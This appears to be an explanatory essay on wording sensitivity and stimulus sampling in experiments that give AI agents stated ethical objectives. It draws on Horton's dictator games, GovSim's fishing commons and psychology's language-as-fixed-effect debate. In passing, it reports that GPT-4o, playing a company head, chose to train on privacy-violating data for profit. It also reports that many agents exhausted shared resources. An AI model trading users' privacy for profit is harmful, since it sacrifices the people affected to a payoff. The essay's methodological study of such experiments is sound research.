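# Wording sensitivity and stimulus sampling in experiments that give AI agents a stated ethical objective

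## Giving an AI agent an ethical objective, and the experiment with one wording per value

Wording sensitivity is the degree to which an AI system behaves differently when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning. It complicates experiments that compare the effects of different ethical aims. In these experiments, researchers tell a language model in a sentence or two to maximise everyone's welfare, keep to certain duties or care about other people, then put it in a situation where those aims can lead to different choices. They compare how the differently instructed systems behave and report the difference as an effect of the ethical aim. Usually each aim gets a single text, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the aim and how much from its wording. Experimenters can address this through stimulus sampling, which means writing many texts for each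 aim and checking whether the result holds across them.

### Agents, system prompts and runs

A large language model is a program that takes some text, predicts which word is likely to come next, adds that word and repeats. The text it starts from is its prompt. A model becomes an agent when software describes a situation to it, asks it for a decision and carries the decision out. The agents in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) had a fairly typical design. Each prompt contained a description of the setting, a memory and the current task. In every round the agent chose an action, saw the outcome and wrote down some thoughts about it. Its memory held the thoughts from the last three rounds.

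The developer or experimenter writes the system prompt, which comes before all other text and sets out the agent's role, the rules and sometimes its aims. In one system prompt from Backmann and colleagues, the agent is John, the head of a technology company, who must decide each month whether to train his product on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates it. In the reply they print, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the violation because it promised more profit. Backmann and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goals because they wanted to see how a model handles a moral situation on its own. An experiment on stated ethical objectives adds an explicit aim to the prompt.

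System prompts can change an agent's behaviour. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of how agents share out money, short default system prompts had only a small effect, while more elaborate ones, such as those from DeepSeek and Grok, made several models more generous. Because the study swapped whole system prompts, it does not show what effect rewording an ethical objective would have.

An agent may act differently from one run to the next, even when the prompt is identical. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Higher temperatures make less probable words more likely to be picked, so the answers vary.

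A run is one execution of the experiment with all texts fixed. In a long game, a run can contain dozens of decisions. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, agents played a fishing game of up to twelve simulated months at temperature 0.8, with five complete runs for each fixed condition.

Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the variation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a temperature of zero for the original version of that game and still ran each simulation five times, with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Across three scenarios, that made fifteen simulations per model. GPT-4 kept the shared resource alive for the full twelve months in one of its fifteen (6.7%). Its other four simulations of the same scenario ended early.

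### Utilitarian, deontological and prosocial instructions

A utilitarian instruction, such as "Maximise the total welfare of everyone affected", directs the agent to choose whatever produces the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. A deontological instruction, such as "Keep every promise you make, whatever the consequences", directs the agent to follow certain rules or duties even when breaking them would lead to a better result.

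*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. A utilitarian system would recommend the action with the fewest casualties, while a deontological system would follow a rule, such as never intentionally sacrificing a passenger or a pedestrian, even if that led to more casualties.

Real instructions often mix an ethical theory with more general moral language. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reproduces the prompt for an agent that plays text-based games with moral choices in them. The prompt contains a request for the agent's "best behavior", the conduct of "a good and moral person", followed by "Follow deontological rules" and a list of prohibitions. Only the second part is specifically deontological, since a utilitarian would also want to be a good and moral person. If the agent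 behaves well, either part could be the reason.

Prosocial instructions are less specific than both. They direct the agent to care about others or help them, but do not state how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss or which rules the agent must never break. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) described one of their agents as "a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others".

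### Three games

Experimenters mostly measure the effects of these aims using games borrowed from economics. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which competent agents that each act rationally for the person they represent can still produce a poor result for the group (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*).

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest of these. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Phelps and Russell used, both earn $5 if both cooperate and both earn $3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $7 and the other earns nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($7 against $5, or $3 against nothing), but two players who both defect each earn less than two who both cooperate.

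In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money, and the other must accept the decision. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, the dictator has no strategic reason to share, so experimenters read the choice as a fairly direct sign of how much weight the dictator gives to the other person.

In the shared-resource game, several agents draw on a stock that regrows. The best-known scenario in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' version of the game, is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers decide privately how much to catch, and afterwards they can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishers can safely take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 60, the lake recovers only to 80, and the safe catch for the next month falls to 40. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses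 and fishing ends. The usual measures are how many months the stock survives and how much the agents catch.

### Horton's one-sentence preferences

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) is a clear early example of the usual design. John Horton, an economist at MIT, wanted to know whether language models could stand in for human subjects when economists try out ideas for experiments. He used GPT-3, which OpenAI has since retired, so his results are now of historical interest. The paper's experiments cost about $50 in total.

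For one of them, he took six simple dictator games from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 study of human subjects. In each game, person B chooses between two ways of paying herself and person A. In Berk29, for instance, B can give both players 400, or take 400 herself and give A 750. In the 2002 study, 31% of the subjects chose the even split and 68% chose the larger payment to A.

Horton put one sentence before the description of the game. For the agent meant to dislike inequality, it was "You only care about fairness between players." For the efficient agent, it was "You only care about the total payoff of both players", and for the selfish one, "You only care about your own payoff." Another agent got no such sentence.

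With text-davinci-003, the most capable version of GPT-3 he tried, the agents almost always followed their stated objectives. The efficient agent always chose the larger total. The selfish agent always took the larger payoff for itself, and in Berk29, where its own payoff was the same either way, it chose the option that gave A more. The fairness agent chose the smaller gap between the players except in Berk23, where it chose 800 for A and 200 for B over nothing for either. The agent with no stated preference behaved like the efficient one.

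The sentences had little effect on three weaker versions of GPT-3, which picked the option called "Left" nearly every time. "Left" was usually the selfish choice, but Horton noted that the models might have just picked whichever option came first.

The February 2026 revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, by Horton, Filippas and Manning, repeats the dictator games on four newer models at temperature 1, with each agent playing each game 100 times. The agents again followed their instructions in nearly all cases, although DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B, like GPT-3, did not choose the option in Berk23 that gives everyone nothing. The revision tests more models and states the number of runs, but it still uses only the one original sentence for each preference.

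Horton noted in 2023 that such experiments are cheap enough to try many variations of wording, and he tried one in another part of the paper. He asked agents with assigned political views to judge a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, and in half the cases he replaced "raises the price to" with the neutral "changes the price to". At a new price of $20, the socialist agents answered "Very Unfair" to "raises" and "Unfair" to "changes". The other agents' answers did not change. This test varied the wording of the scenario, but he did not vary the preference sentences in the dictator games.

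### One text against another

Horton compared two sentences that differ in more than the value they state. The model can calculate the "total payoff of both players", but it has to work out what "fairness between players" requires.

In Berk23, the agent told to value fairness did not choose the option that left both people with nothing. Horton took this as a sign that even an agent that dislikes inequality has a limit. That may be right, but the wording could also explain the choice. In ordinary English, fairness hardly ever requires anyone to throw away 1,000 dollars to make two people equal. An agent told to care only about the gap between the two payoffs might have chosen the zeros. With only one wording per preference, we can't tell whether the limit comes from the value or from the word "fairness".

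This was a small problem for his purpose. He wanted to show that a preference written into a prompt can steer a capable model at all, and he used games in which each sentence nearly determines the answer. The problem is larger for researchers who want to claim that utilitarian agents cooperate more than deontological ones, or deceive less. Their finding is the size and direction of a difference, and both might change if the same values were worded differently.

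The same question arises outside games. Lyu and colleagues built one chatbot on deontological principles and another on utilitarian ones, and had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with one or the other. Afterwards, the two groups differed in the direction of their chatbots' principles, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations in deontological inclination and nearly one in utilitarian inclination. A separate validation study confirmed that each chatbot's replies fitted its principles. This check is useful, but a second pair of chatbots could pass it and still shift people's inclinations by a different amount.

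An invented example helps distinguish the sources of variation. Suppose two agents promise each other that they will cooperate, then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma at temperature 1. The experimenter writes two sentences for each of two values and runs the game 100 times with each sentence.

| Value | Wording | Runs in which the agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | "Maximise the total welfare of everyone affected." | 80 of 100 |
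| Utilitarian | "Act so that everyone affected is, taken together, as well off as possible." | 60 of 100 |
| Promise-keeping | "Keep every promise you make, whatever the consequences." | 65 of 100 |
| Promise-keeping | "Never break a promise, even if breaking it would do more good." | 85 of 100 |

The first source of variation is the run. Under the first sentence, the agent cooperates 80 times and defects 20 times, even though the prompt is identical each time. The second source is the wording. Cooperation rates differ by 20 percentage points between the two utilitarian sentences, and by the same amount between the two sentences about promises. The third source is the value, which the experimenter set out to study. Averaged over their sentences, the utilitarian agents cooperate in 70% of runs and the promise-keepers in 75%.

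If the experimenter had written only the first sentence for each value, the utilitarian agent would have come out 15 points more cooperative, and with only the second sentence, 25 points less cooperative. The experimenter could have reported either result as the effect of utilitarianism.

Running the experiment more times gives a more precise estimate of the difference between these two sentences, but no information about other sentences for the same two values. With 100 runs per sentence, the standard error of the 15-point difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 6 points. With 10,000 runs per sentence, it is about 0.6 points.

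More runs still help when the main worry is noise between runs. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to an established group of agents, with the goal of maximising its own profit and no concern for the others. The share of simulations in which the resource lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. With fifteen simulations in each condition, that is a drop from eight to five, which chance alone could easily produce. The group's other results also got worse, so the harm is probably real. Another hundred simulations would settle whether this newcomer, with this text, shortens the life of the resource. To learn whether selfish newcomers in general do so, experimenters would have to write the goal in other words too, much as Phelps and Russell did when they extended Horton's design with three role descriptions for each disposition. They would have to treat wording as a random factor, a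 sample from the many texts that could have stated the goal, rather than as a fixed one.

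## Why the words of an instruction are a sample

The argument for treating wording as a random factor has four steps:

1. The researcher wants a conclusion about a value, such as utilitarianism, and writes a sentence only in order to state it.
2. Many other sentences could have stated the same value.
3. Agents behave differently depending on which of those sentences they get.
4. A researcher who calculates the margin of error only from differences between runs therefore makes it too small, because the choice of sentence adds an error of its own.

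In the invented experiment with promises, for example, a margin of error that is correct for the two sentences would be far too small for the two values.

A factor is fixed if the researcher wants to draw a conclusion only about the levels in the experiment, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger set that the conclusion should cover. Researchers already treat runs as random, because they want conclusions that apply beyond the particular hundred games a model played. But when they test each value with only one sentence, they in effect treat the wording as fixed, even if they then write about utilitarian or selfish agents in general.

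### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists made this argument long before language models could take instructions. Egon Brunswik, who stated it most fully in a 1956 book, accused his colleagues of a "double standard". As the Brunswik Society (2022) recounts, he complained that they sampled their human subjects with great care but readily generalised from the few objects and conditions in the laboratory to everything outside it.

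E. B. Coleman applied the point to language in *Generalizing to a Language Population* (1964), and Herbert Clark named the mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose fifty people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A standard statistical test estimates whether another fifty people would also read these nouns faster than these verbs. But the experimenter wants to conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, and twenty of each is a small sample of English. A few awkward verbs could have produced the whole difference, and another fifty readers would find the same verbs awkward. Clark wanted researchers to use a test that accounts for sampling both the people and the words.

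Many language researchers took his advice. At first they ran separate tests for people and for words, and later they used the single models that Baayen recommended in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*. Social psychologists were slower to take it up. In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny still used the phrase "pervasive but largely ignored problem" in the title of their paper on treating stimuli as a random factor. A stimulus is whatever the experimenter presents to participants, such as a word, a face or a story. A blog post about their paper, *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012), explains that standard analyses in psychology treat participants as random and stimuli as fixed.

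Tal Yarkoni took the complaint further in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). He argued that psychologists routinely make claims far broader than their statistics support, because they leave out variation in stimuli, tasks and research sites. One of his examples is the finding that people who watch a video of a robber and then describe his face in words become worse at picking him out of a line-up. About thirty laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 participants. They all used the same video, so the project had a sample of only one for any claim about faces in general.

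### One child and one adult

In Yarkoni's example, everyone saw the same robber, whether or not they had to describe him. Using a single video limits how far the finding extends, but it can't by itself explain why one group did worse than the other. The problem is more serious when the stimulus differs between the groups, which was the concern of Wells and Windschitl (1999) in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*. If one group hears a speech from a man and the other hears it from a woman, the speakers differ in sex and in everything else that distinguishes those two people, so the experimenter may have measured the effect of a voice or a haircut rather than of sex. Wells and Windschitl say that such an experiment has, in effect, a sample size of one, however many participants take part.

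Wells had run into this problem in research on child witnesses. Some studies found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, others found no difference, and a few found that jurors believed six- to eight-year-olds more than adults. The researchers had controlled the testimony with a script, but most had used only one child and one adult. Wells and two colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses and had seven people rate each one. Credibility varied far more within age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which explains why the earlier studies disagreed.

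A researcher who compares one utilitarian sentence with one deontological sentence is in much the same position. The agents differ in the value they have to pursue, but also in the instruction's length and forcefulness, how easily a model can work out what it requires, and the associations of its words.

Wells and Windschitl describe three ways such a comparison can go wrong. The researcher may find a difference between the categories where none exists, miss a real difference, or find a difference in the wrong direction. Wells and Windschitl call the last of these diametrical error. It happens in the invented experiment if the experimenter writes only the first sentence for each value. Adding participants, or runs with a language model, makes diametrical error more likely, because with enough of them even a misleading difference between two stimuli becomes statistically significant.

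A large difference can still come from the particular stimuli chosen. An experimenter who happened to pick the most credible child and the least credible adult would report a huge effect of age. Finding that the effect depends on another factor does not help much either. Suppose that utilitarian agents share more than deontological ones in the dictator game but cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma. Wells and Windschitl argue that such a pattern does not rule out a quirk of wording, because the particular sentence could interact with the game just as easily as the value could.

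They also wanted to know why researchers overlook the problem. They emailed a description of an invented study to psychologists and students and asked whether its conclusion was valid. In the study, a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions. The man got them from 88% of the people he approached and the woman from 57%, and the researcher concluded that gender matters. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members who read about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice" objected that the study had used only one of each. When the description called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% objected. Only 48 faculty members replied, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large. A writer on AI agents could likewise replace "the utilitarian agent" with "the agent that we told to maximise the total welfare of everyone affected".

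### Greene's personal dilemmas

In research on how people make utilitarian and deontological judgments, a few texts produced one finding. The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that people reach typically deontological judgments through automatic emotional responses and typically utilitarian ones through slower, controlled thinking. In 2001, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged sixty written dilemmas.

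In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the only way to save them is to push a very large stranger onto the tracks. Most people say pushing him would be wrong, but most also say it would be acceptable to hit a switch that sends the trolley towards one workman instead of five. Greene's team needed many dilemmas of each kind to get enough data from the scanner. They classed a dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and do more than deflect an existing threat, and classed the other moral dilemmas as "impersonal".

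People took longer to approve of a personal harm than to disapprove of it. Greene's team took this as a sign that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie (2009) reanalyzed the data one dilemma at a time. Several of the personal dilemmas gave no good utilitarian reason for the harm. In one from the 2001 set, for instance, an architect considers pushing a hated boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly disapproved of such actions, which lowered the average time for disapproval. McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people had approved. In the rest, approving of a personal harm took no longer than disapproving.

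Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the difference was an artifact and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". He did not think it refuted his theory, which by then had other support. For example, patients with certain kinds of brain damage made more utilitarian judgments, and in his own 2008 experiment a distracting task slowed people's utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones.

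He explained how the mistake happened in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he circulated as a work in progress. The 2001 analysis had treated participants as a random factor, which was normal practice. His team had not run a second analysis by dilemma, which he acknowledged would have revealed the problem. For the 2008 experiment, they left out the dilemmas that had distorted the earlier result and analysed the data both by participant and by dilemma. The pattern was weaker when they treated the dilemmas as random, but it held.

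Greene's team had written many texts for each category, but they averaged over the texts without checking how much each contributed. An experimenter with twenty utilitarian sentences could make the same mistake if two or three of them are badly written and the analysis pools all the runs.

The details of even a well-known stimulus can change when people refer to it by its label. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, checked the original text of the switch case and found that it made the reader the trolley's driver. Peter Singer, a philosopher who drew moral conclusions from the research, had described a bystander beside the tracks. Some philosophers think this difference matters a great deal. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, came to believe that the driver may turn the trolley but the bystander may not.

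### Fifteen teams and five hypotheses

McGuire and colleagues could examine only the dilemmas that Greene's team had written. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (2020), Justin Landy and colleagues measured how much a result depends on who writes the materials. They gave fifteen research teams the same five hypotheses, on moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. One was that an extreme first offer makes people trust a negotiator less. Each team designed its own experiments without seeing the others' work. The organisers recruited more than 15,000 participants and randomly assigned them to versions of the experiments.

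For four of the five hypotheses, some teams' materials produced a statistically significant effect in one direction and other teams' materials produced one in the opposite direction. Even for the hypothesis on which the teams agreed most closely, the estimates ran from 0.37 standard deviations in one direction to 0.26 in the other. When Landy and colleagues combined all the results, they found support for two of the five hypotheses. The teams' skill explained almost none of the variation, so the variation was not simply due to a few teams doing bad work.

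This is strong evidence that competent researchers can turn one idea into materials that produce contradictory results, but rewording a single instruction probably has a smaller effect. The teams could choose their own scenarios, questions and measures, so two experiments on trust in negotiation could have shared almost no sentences. An experimenter who replaces "total welfare" with "taken together, as well off as possible" changes far less, and the agent still plays the same game.

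### Whether the choice of sentence matters

These studies used human participants and varied the witness, the scenario or the entire set of materials. Whether language models behave differently under different statements of the same value is a separate empirical question, and the answer may well vary between experiments. Horton's efficient agent had to do little more than add two numbers, so another sentence asking for the largest total would probably have led to the same choices. An agent in the fishing game has to work out what concern for others means when there are five fishers, a shrinking stock and some promises from last month, so the wording could matter much more there.

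Wells and Windschitl agree that one stimulus can be enough when the members of a category hardly differ in their effect, but they distrust how researchers decide this. People tend to judge by how easily they can imagine differences within the category, and they imagine them poorly when the category has a familiar name. For example, it is easier to see that Fred and Mirajoul can't stand for all one-syllable and all multi-syllable names than that one man can't stand for all men. "Utilitarian" and "deontological" are also familiar names, at least to the people who design experiments with AI agents, so they may overlook differences among the instructions that each name covers.

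Even when a value has a standard formulation, an experiment may need to sample other wordings, because a typical example can mislead. Wells and Windschitl imagine a study of whether rock music disturbs learning more than classical music, with the Rolling Stones representing rock and Beethoven representing classical. Both seem like natural choices, but both may be closer to the ideal of their category than to its average. A textbook definition of utilitarianism could have the same problem. People who want an agent to do the most good for everyone will often write something looser, and the agent might behave differently under what they write.

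An instruction that names the value instead of defining it, such as "You are a utilitarian", is still only one of several possible wordings. Others include "Follow utilitarian ethics" and "Decide as a utilitarian would". Naming the value also leaves the model to supply the content from what it has learned about the word, which may include many caricatures.

### When only one prompt matters

A company that will run its AI agent with one exact prompt might argue that it needn't worry about wording sensitivity. If it has tested that prompt thousands of times and the agent keeps its promises, the company might see no reason to care what the agent would have done under a paraphrase.

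For that purpose the company is right. Its claim is about one particular text, so wording is a fixed factor, and it should spend its budget on more runs and more realistic situations rather than on paraphrases. The same is true of a company that wants to know which of two drafts of a prompt works better. Some research is also about particular texts, as when *Benevolent Dictators?* compared the effects of elaborate system prompts such as DeepSeek's and Grok's.

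Treating the prompt as fixed does limit what the company can conclude. Wolsiefer and colleagues, writing about tests of unconscious attitudes, point out that results from an analysis with fixed stimuli extend to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. Similarly, a test of a deployed agent covers only the prompt as it was worded on the day of the test. If someone later shortens it, translates it into Japanese or adds a paragraph about refunds, the company has no data on the new version. Another company that wants the same behaviour can copy the prompt, but it can't assume that a differently worded version will work as well.

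The company also can't say why the prompt works. Suppose it tests one utilitarian and one deontological prompt for a customer-service agent, and the deontological one leads to fewer false promises. It can safely use that prompt. But if it decides that duties are better than welfare for all its agents, and has its staff write deontological prompts for ten other products, it is relying on a claim about the value after testing only one sentence for each value.

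Researchers can seldom answer criticism of their wording by claiming results only for the exact sentence they tested, because that would leave them very little to report. Hardly anyone will deploy an agent with the instruction "You only care about fairness between players", for example. The sentence is interesting because it states a preference that people have and that economists study.

### Replies to Clark

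In a 1976 comment on Clark's paper, the psychologists Edward Wike and James Church objected that experimenters rarely draw their words at random from a defined population, and so should not treat them as a random sample. They also feared that Clark's stricter test would cause researchers to miss real effects. They thought researchers should find out whether a result was general by repeating the experiment with other materials.

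Experimenters don't draw words at random, but they don't draw people at random either. Most use whichever students or volunteers they can get, and they still treat participants as a random factor. Wells and Windschitl, following the statistician David Kenny, conclude that researchers may do the same with stimuli, however they chose them. But if an experimenter writes twenty paraphrases in the same style, the statistics will describe how much sentences in that style differ, and a sentence from someone else might fall well outside the range. Even so, twenty similar paraphrases provide some information about differences between sentences, while a single sentence provides none.

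Wike and Church had a stronger argument when they warned that stricter tests would miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the true effect was zero. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for sampling of only participants or only items could produce at least ten times as many false positives as they should. The stricter tests, which allowed for both, were too cautious when the items differed little. The statistical power a researcher loses by allowing for wording therefore depends on how much wording matters, which researchers can learn only by trying several wordings.

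Repeating experiments with other materials is worthwhile and amounts to stimulus sampling spread over several papers, but researchers who repeat an experiment usually reuse the original materials. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that these researchers should draw new stimuli just as they recruit new participants. As a warning, they cite the "risky shift", the once-famous finding that people make bolder decisions after discussing them in a group. Almost all the research on it used a single set of stories, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

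Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) raised a different objection in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They pointed out that Clark's argument assumes the experimenter picks the words for each condition independently. Careful experimenters instead match the words for length and frequency, or use the same words in both conditions with different groups of people. Much of the variation between words then affects both conditions equally and drops out of the comparison. They argued that the ordinary test is good enough in such cases.

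This kind of matching proved useful in research on moral judgment after the trouble with Greene's dilemmas. Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) wrote 24 stories, each with a personal and an impersonal way of killing one person to save several. The two endings differed in length by at most two words, and each participant saw only one ending per story. An unusual story could no longer distort only one category. People approved of the personal killings less often, even when the analysis treated the stories, rather than the participants, as its cases.

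Experimenters can do some of this with instructions. Horton's sentences share the frame "You only care about", so the frame can't explain why his agents differed. But the words that fill it ("fairness between players", "the total payoff of both players") state the preference, so they can't be the same for two different preferences. The doubt about his fairness agent also came from those words. Matching the rest of the sentence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the experimenter still has only one phrase for each value.

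More recently, Simonsohn, Montealegre, and Evangelidis (2025) have disputed the purpose of using many stimuli. In *Stimulus Plots*, they argue that psychologists have been thinking about stimulus selection in the wrong way for at least sixty years. In their view, researchers should choose stimuli for internal validity rather than for their resemblance to the stimuli left out. Internal validity means that the supposed cause produced the effect, not something that happened to accompany it.

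In experiments on stated values, a large collection of paraphrases may share a flaw. Twenty sentences about "fairness" would all leave the agent to decide what fairness requires. The experimenter would learn more from adding an instruction that removes the ambiguity, such as "You only care about making the gap between the two payoffs as small as possible."

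## When two wordings state the same value

An instruction to minimize the gap between two payoffs is clearer than Horton's sentence about fairness, but it may also state a different value. If it does, an experimenter who treated the two sentences as interchangeable would mistake the effect of changing the value for an effect of wording. Experimenters therefore need to decide which sentences state the same value before they can measure how much wording matters.

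A paraphrase is a second wording meant to state the same value without adding or removing information. Two conditions make this more precise:

1. An ideal agent, which understands each sentence perfectly and always does what it requires, would make the same choices under both.
2. Neither sentence contains a fact or an argument that the other leaves out.

The first condition refers to an ideal agent because real agents may behave differently under two valid paraphrases. The experimenter wants to measure that difference, so it can't also disqualify a paraphrase.

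### Near misses

Utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise total or average welfare, and someone rewording a sentence can easily switch from one to the other. Suppose an agent is planning a village. One plan gives five people 12 units of welfare each, for a total of 60. Another gives ten people 7 units each, for a total of 70. The agent will choose the larger village if it maximises total welfare and the smaller one if it maximises average welfare.

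The "total" and "average" instructions rank outcomes the same way whenever the number of people is fixed, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order. They are therefore interchangeable in a dictator game, but not in a game where the agents can let newcomers in. An experimenter who reuses a set of paraphrases in a different game has to check again that they are equivalent.

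"Do the greatest good for the greatest number" is a poor paraphrase of "Maximise total welfare" because it is ambiguous. Most people who know the phrase take it as a slogan for utilitarianism, but read literally it can conflict with "Maximise total welfare", even in the prisoner's dilemma that Phelps and Russell used. Suppose the other player defects. If the agent cooperates, the other player gets $7 and the agent gets nothing. If the agent also defects, each gets $3, for a total of $6. "Maximise total welfare" requires the agent to cooperate (counting each dollar as equally valuable to both players). An agent that takes "the greatest number" literally might well defect, because defecting does some good for two people instead of one. Another agent might recognise the slogan, add up the dollars and cooperate.

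Adding a reason to an instruction can also change its effect. "Maximise total welfare, because nobody's happiness counts for more than anyone else's" requires the same choices with or without its second half. But the second half gives the agent an argument for the objective, and that argument mentions a kind of equality. In a dictator game, this could push the agent towards an even split when an uneven one would produce a larger total. If only the utilitarian agents get a reason, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the utilitarian objective from the effect of the argument for it.

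Making a wording stronger or weaker often changes the value it states. Without the word "only", Horton's sentence about fairness would allow an agent to care about its own payoff too, and to trade some fairness for money. Similarly, "Try to keep your promises" permits failures that "Keep every promise you make" forbids.

Length and tone are less clear-cut. A polite sentence and a blunt one can state the same value, and an experimenter may want both, since people write real prompts in both styles. But if one value is stated in long, stern texts and the other in short, friendly ones, any difference in behaviour might come entirely from the length and tone.

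### The universalization sentence in GovSim

Added information is the hardest of these changes to notice when it is phrased as a moral principle. A well-known example is in GovSim, which simulates a society that shares a lake, a pasture or a river.

Piatti and colleagues found that most models exhausted the shared resource within a month or two. They thought the agents were failing to work out the long-term effects of everyone's greed, so they tried universalization, an idea from moral philosophy that goes back to Kant. A person who universalizes asks "What if everybody does that?" before acting. The researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, which in the fishing scenario was "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with F replaced by the current sustainable limit (10 tons per fisher when the lake is full).

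This sentence has the "if everyone" of Kant's question, but it states a fact. It contains no "ought" or request to think about anyone else. It also gives the agents the answer to the arithmetic problem at the centre of the game. The ordinary rules state that each fisherman's goal is to make as much money as he can in the long run, so an agent with no other concern would find the number very useful.

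On average, the sentence lengthened survival by four months and raised each agent's total harvest by 29 units, out of a possible 120. The effects varied widely between models and scenarios. The table gives the mean number of months survived, out of twelve, without and with the sentence.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
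| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |

The three scenarios have the same arithmetic, but Llama-3-70B benefited greatly in the lake scenario and not at all in the pasture scenario. The sentence also differed between scenarios. The pasture version was longer and stated the limit both in flocks of sheep and in the grass they would eat. Because the scenario and the sentence changed together, the results don't show which mattered.

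GPT-4o's results at the lake suggest that the agents responded to the number rather than the principle. Its agents already kept the fish alive all year without the extra sentence, but they were too cautious and caught about 71 tons each. With the sentence, they caught about 117 tons each, close to the maximum of 120. Knowing the limit easily explains this increase, which an appeal to restraint can hardly explain.

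Piatti and colleagues' tests of reasoning support the same conclusion. They gave each model 150 problems that required calculating the sustainable limit, assuming everyone harvests equally. Accuracy on these problems accounted for about three quarters of the variation in survival time between models. This evidence is weaker, because models that calculate well tend to be better at other tasks too. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues also got agents to conserve a shared resource better by having them consider future consequences, which needn't involve a moral principle.

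*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per condition. Survival time rose from one month to twelve for GPT-3.5, from two to twelve for Llama-3-8B, and from one to nearly seven for Mistral-7B. It also rose from one to twelve for GPT-4o-mini, which the original study did not include. Two Llama-2 models lasted no longer, while GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months in both conditions. GPT-4o's catch again rose, from about 71 tons per fisher to about 116.

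The reproduction is good evidence that this sentence helps several weak models. Curvo and colleagues describe its effect as that of instructing agents "to follow the universalization principle", but they used the original sentence, number included, so they could not separate the two either. An experiment that could separate them would need four conditions:

| | Without the limit | With the limit |
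|---|---|---|
| **Without the principle** | The ordinary rules | "The lake can replace 10 tons per fisher this month." |
| **With the principle** | "Before you decide, ask what would happen if everyone fished as much as you." | Both sentences |

If the limit alone worked as well as both sentences together, the principle would add nothing. If the principle alone helped, at least in models that can do the arithmetic, it would have an effect of its own. The table would still include only one wording of each kind of sentence.

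Later papers describe the sentence in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that Piatti's team prompted models to ask the Kantian question, although the printed prompts contain no question. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim without the sentence, calls it a "universalization hint". "Hint" is the better word, because a reader who knows only the label "universalization" would probably conclude that moral reasoning preserved the fish stock.

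### Every text is a compound treatment

An experimenter could separate the principle from the number in GovSim's sentence, but cannot completely separate a value from the length, tone and vocabulary of the sentence that states it. Every text is therefore a compound treatment, meaning that it combines several possible causes.

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, analysed this problem for experiments on people. They use "latent treatment" for a feature that the researcher wants to study but can change only by changing the text. For example, a political scientist can make a campaign advertisement more negative only by changing its words, which may change other features too.

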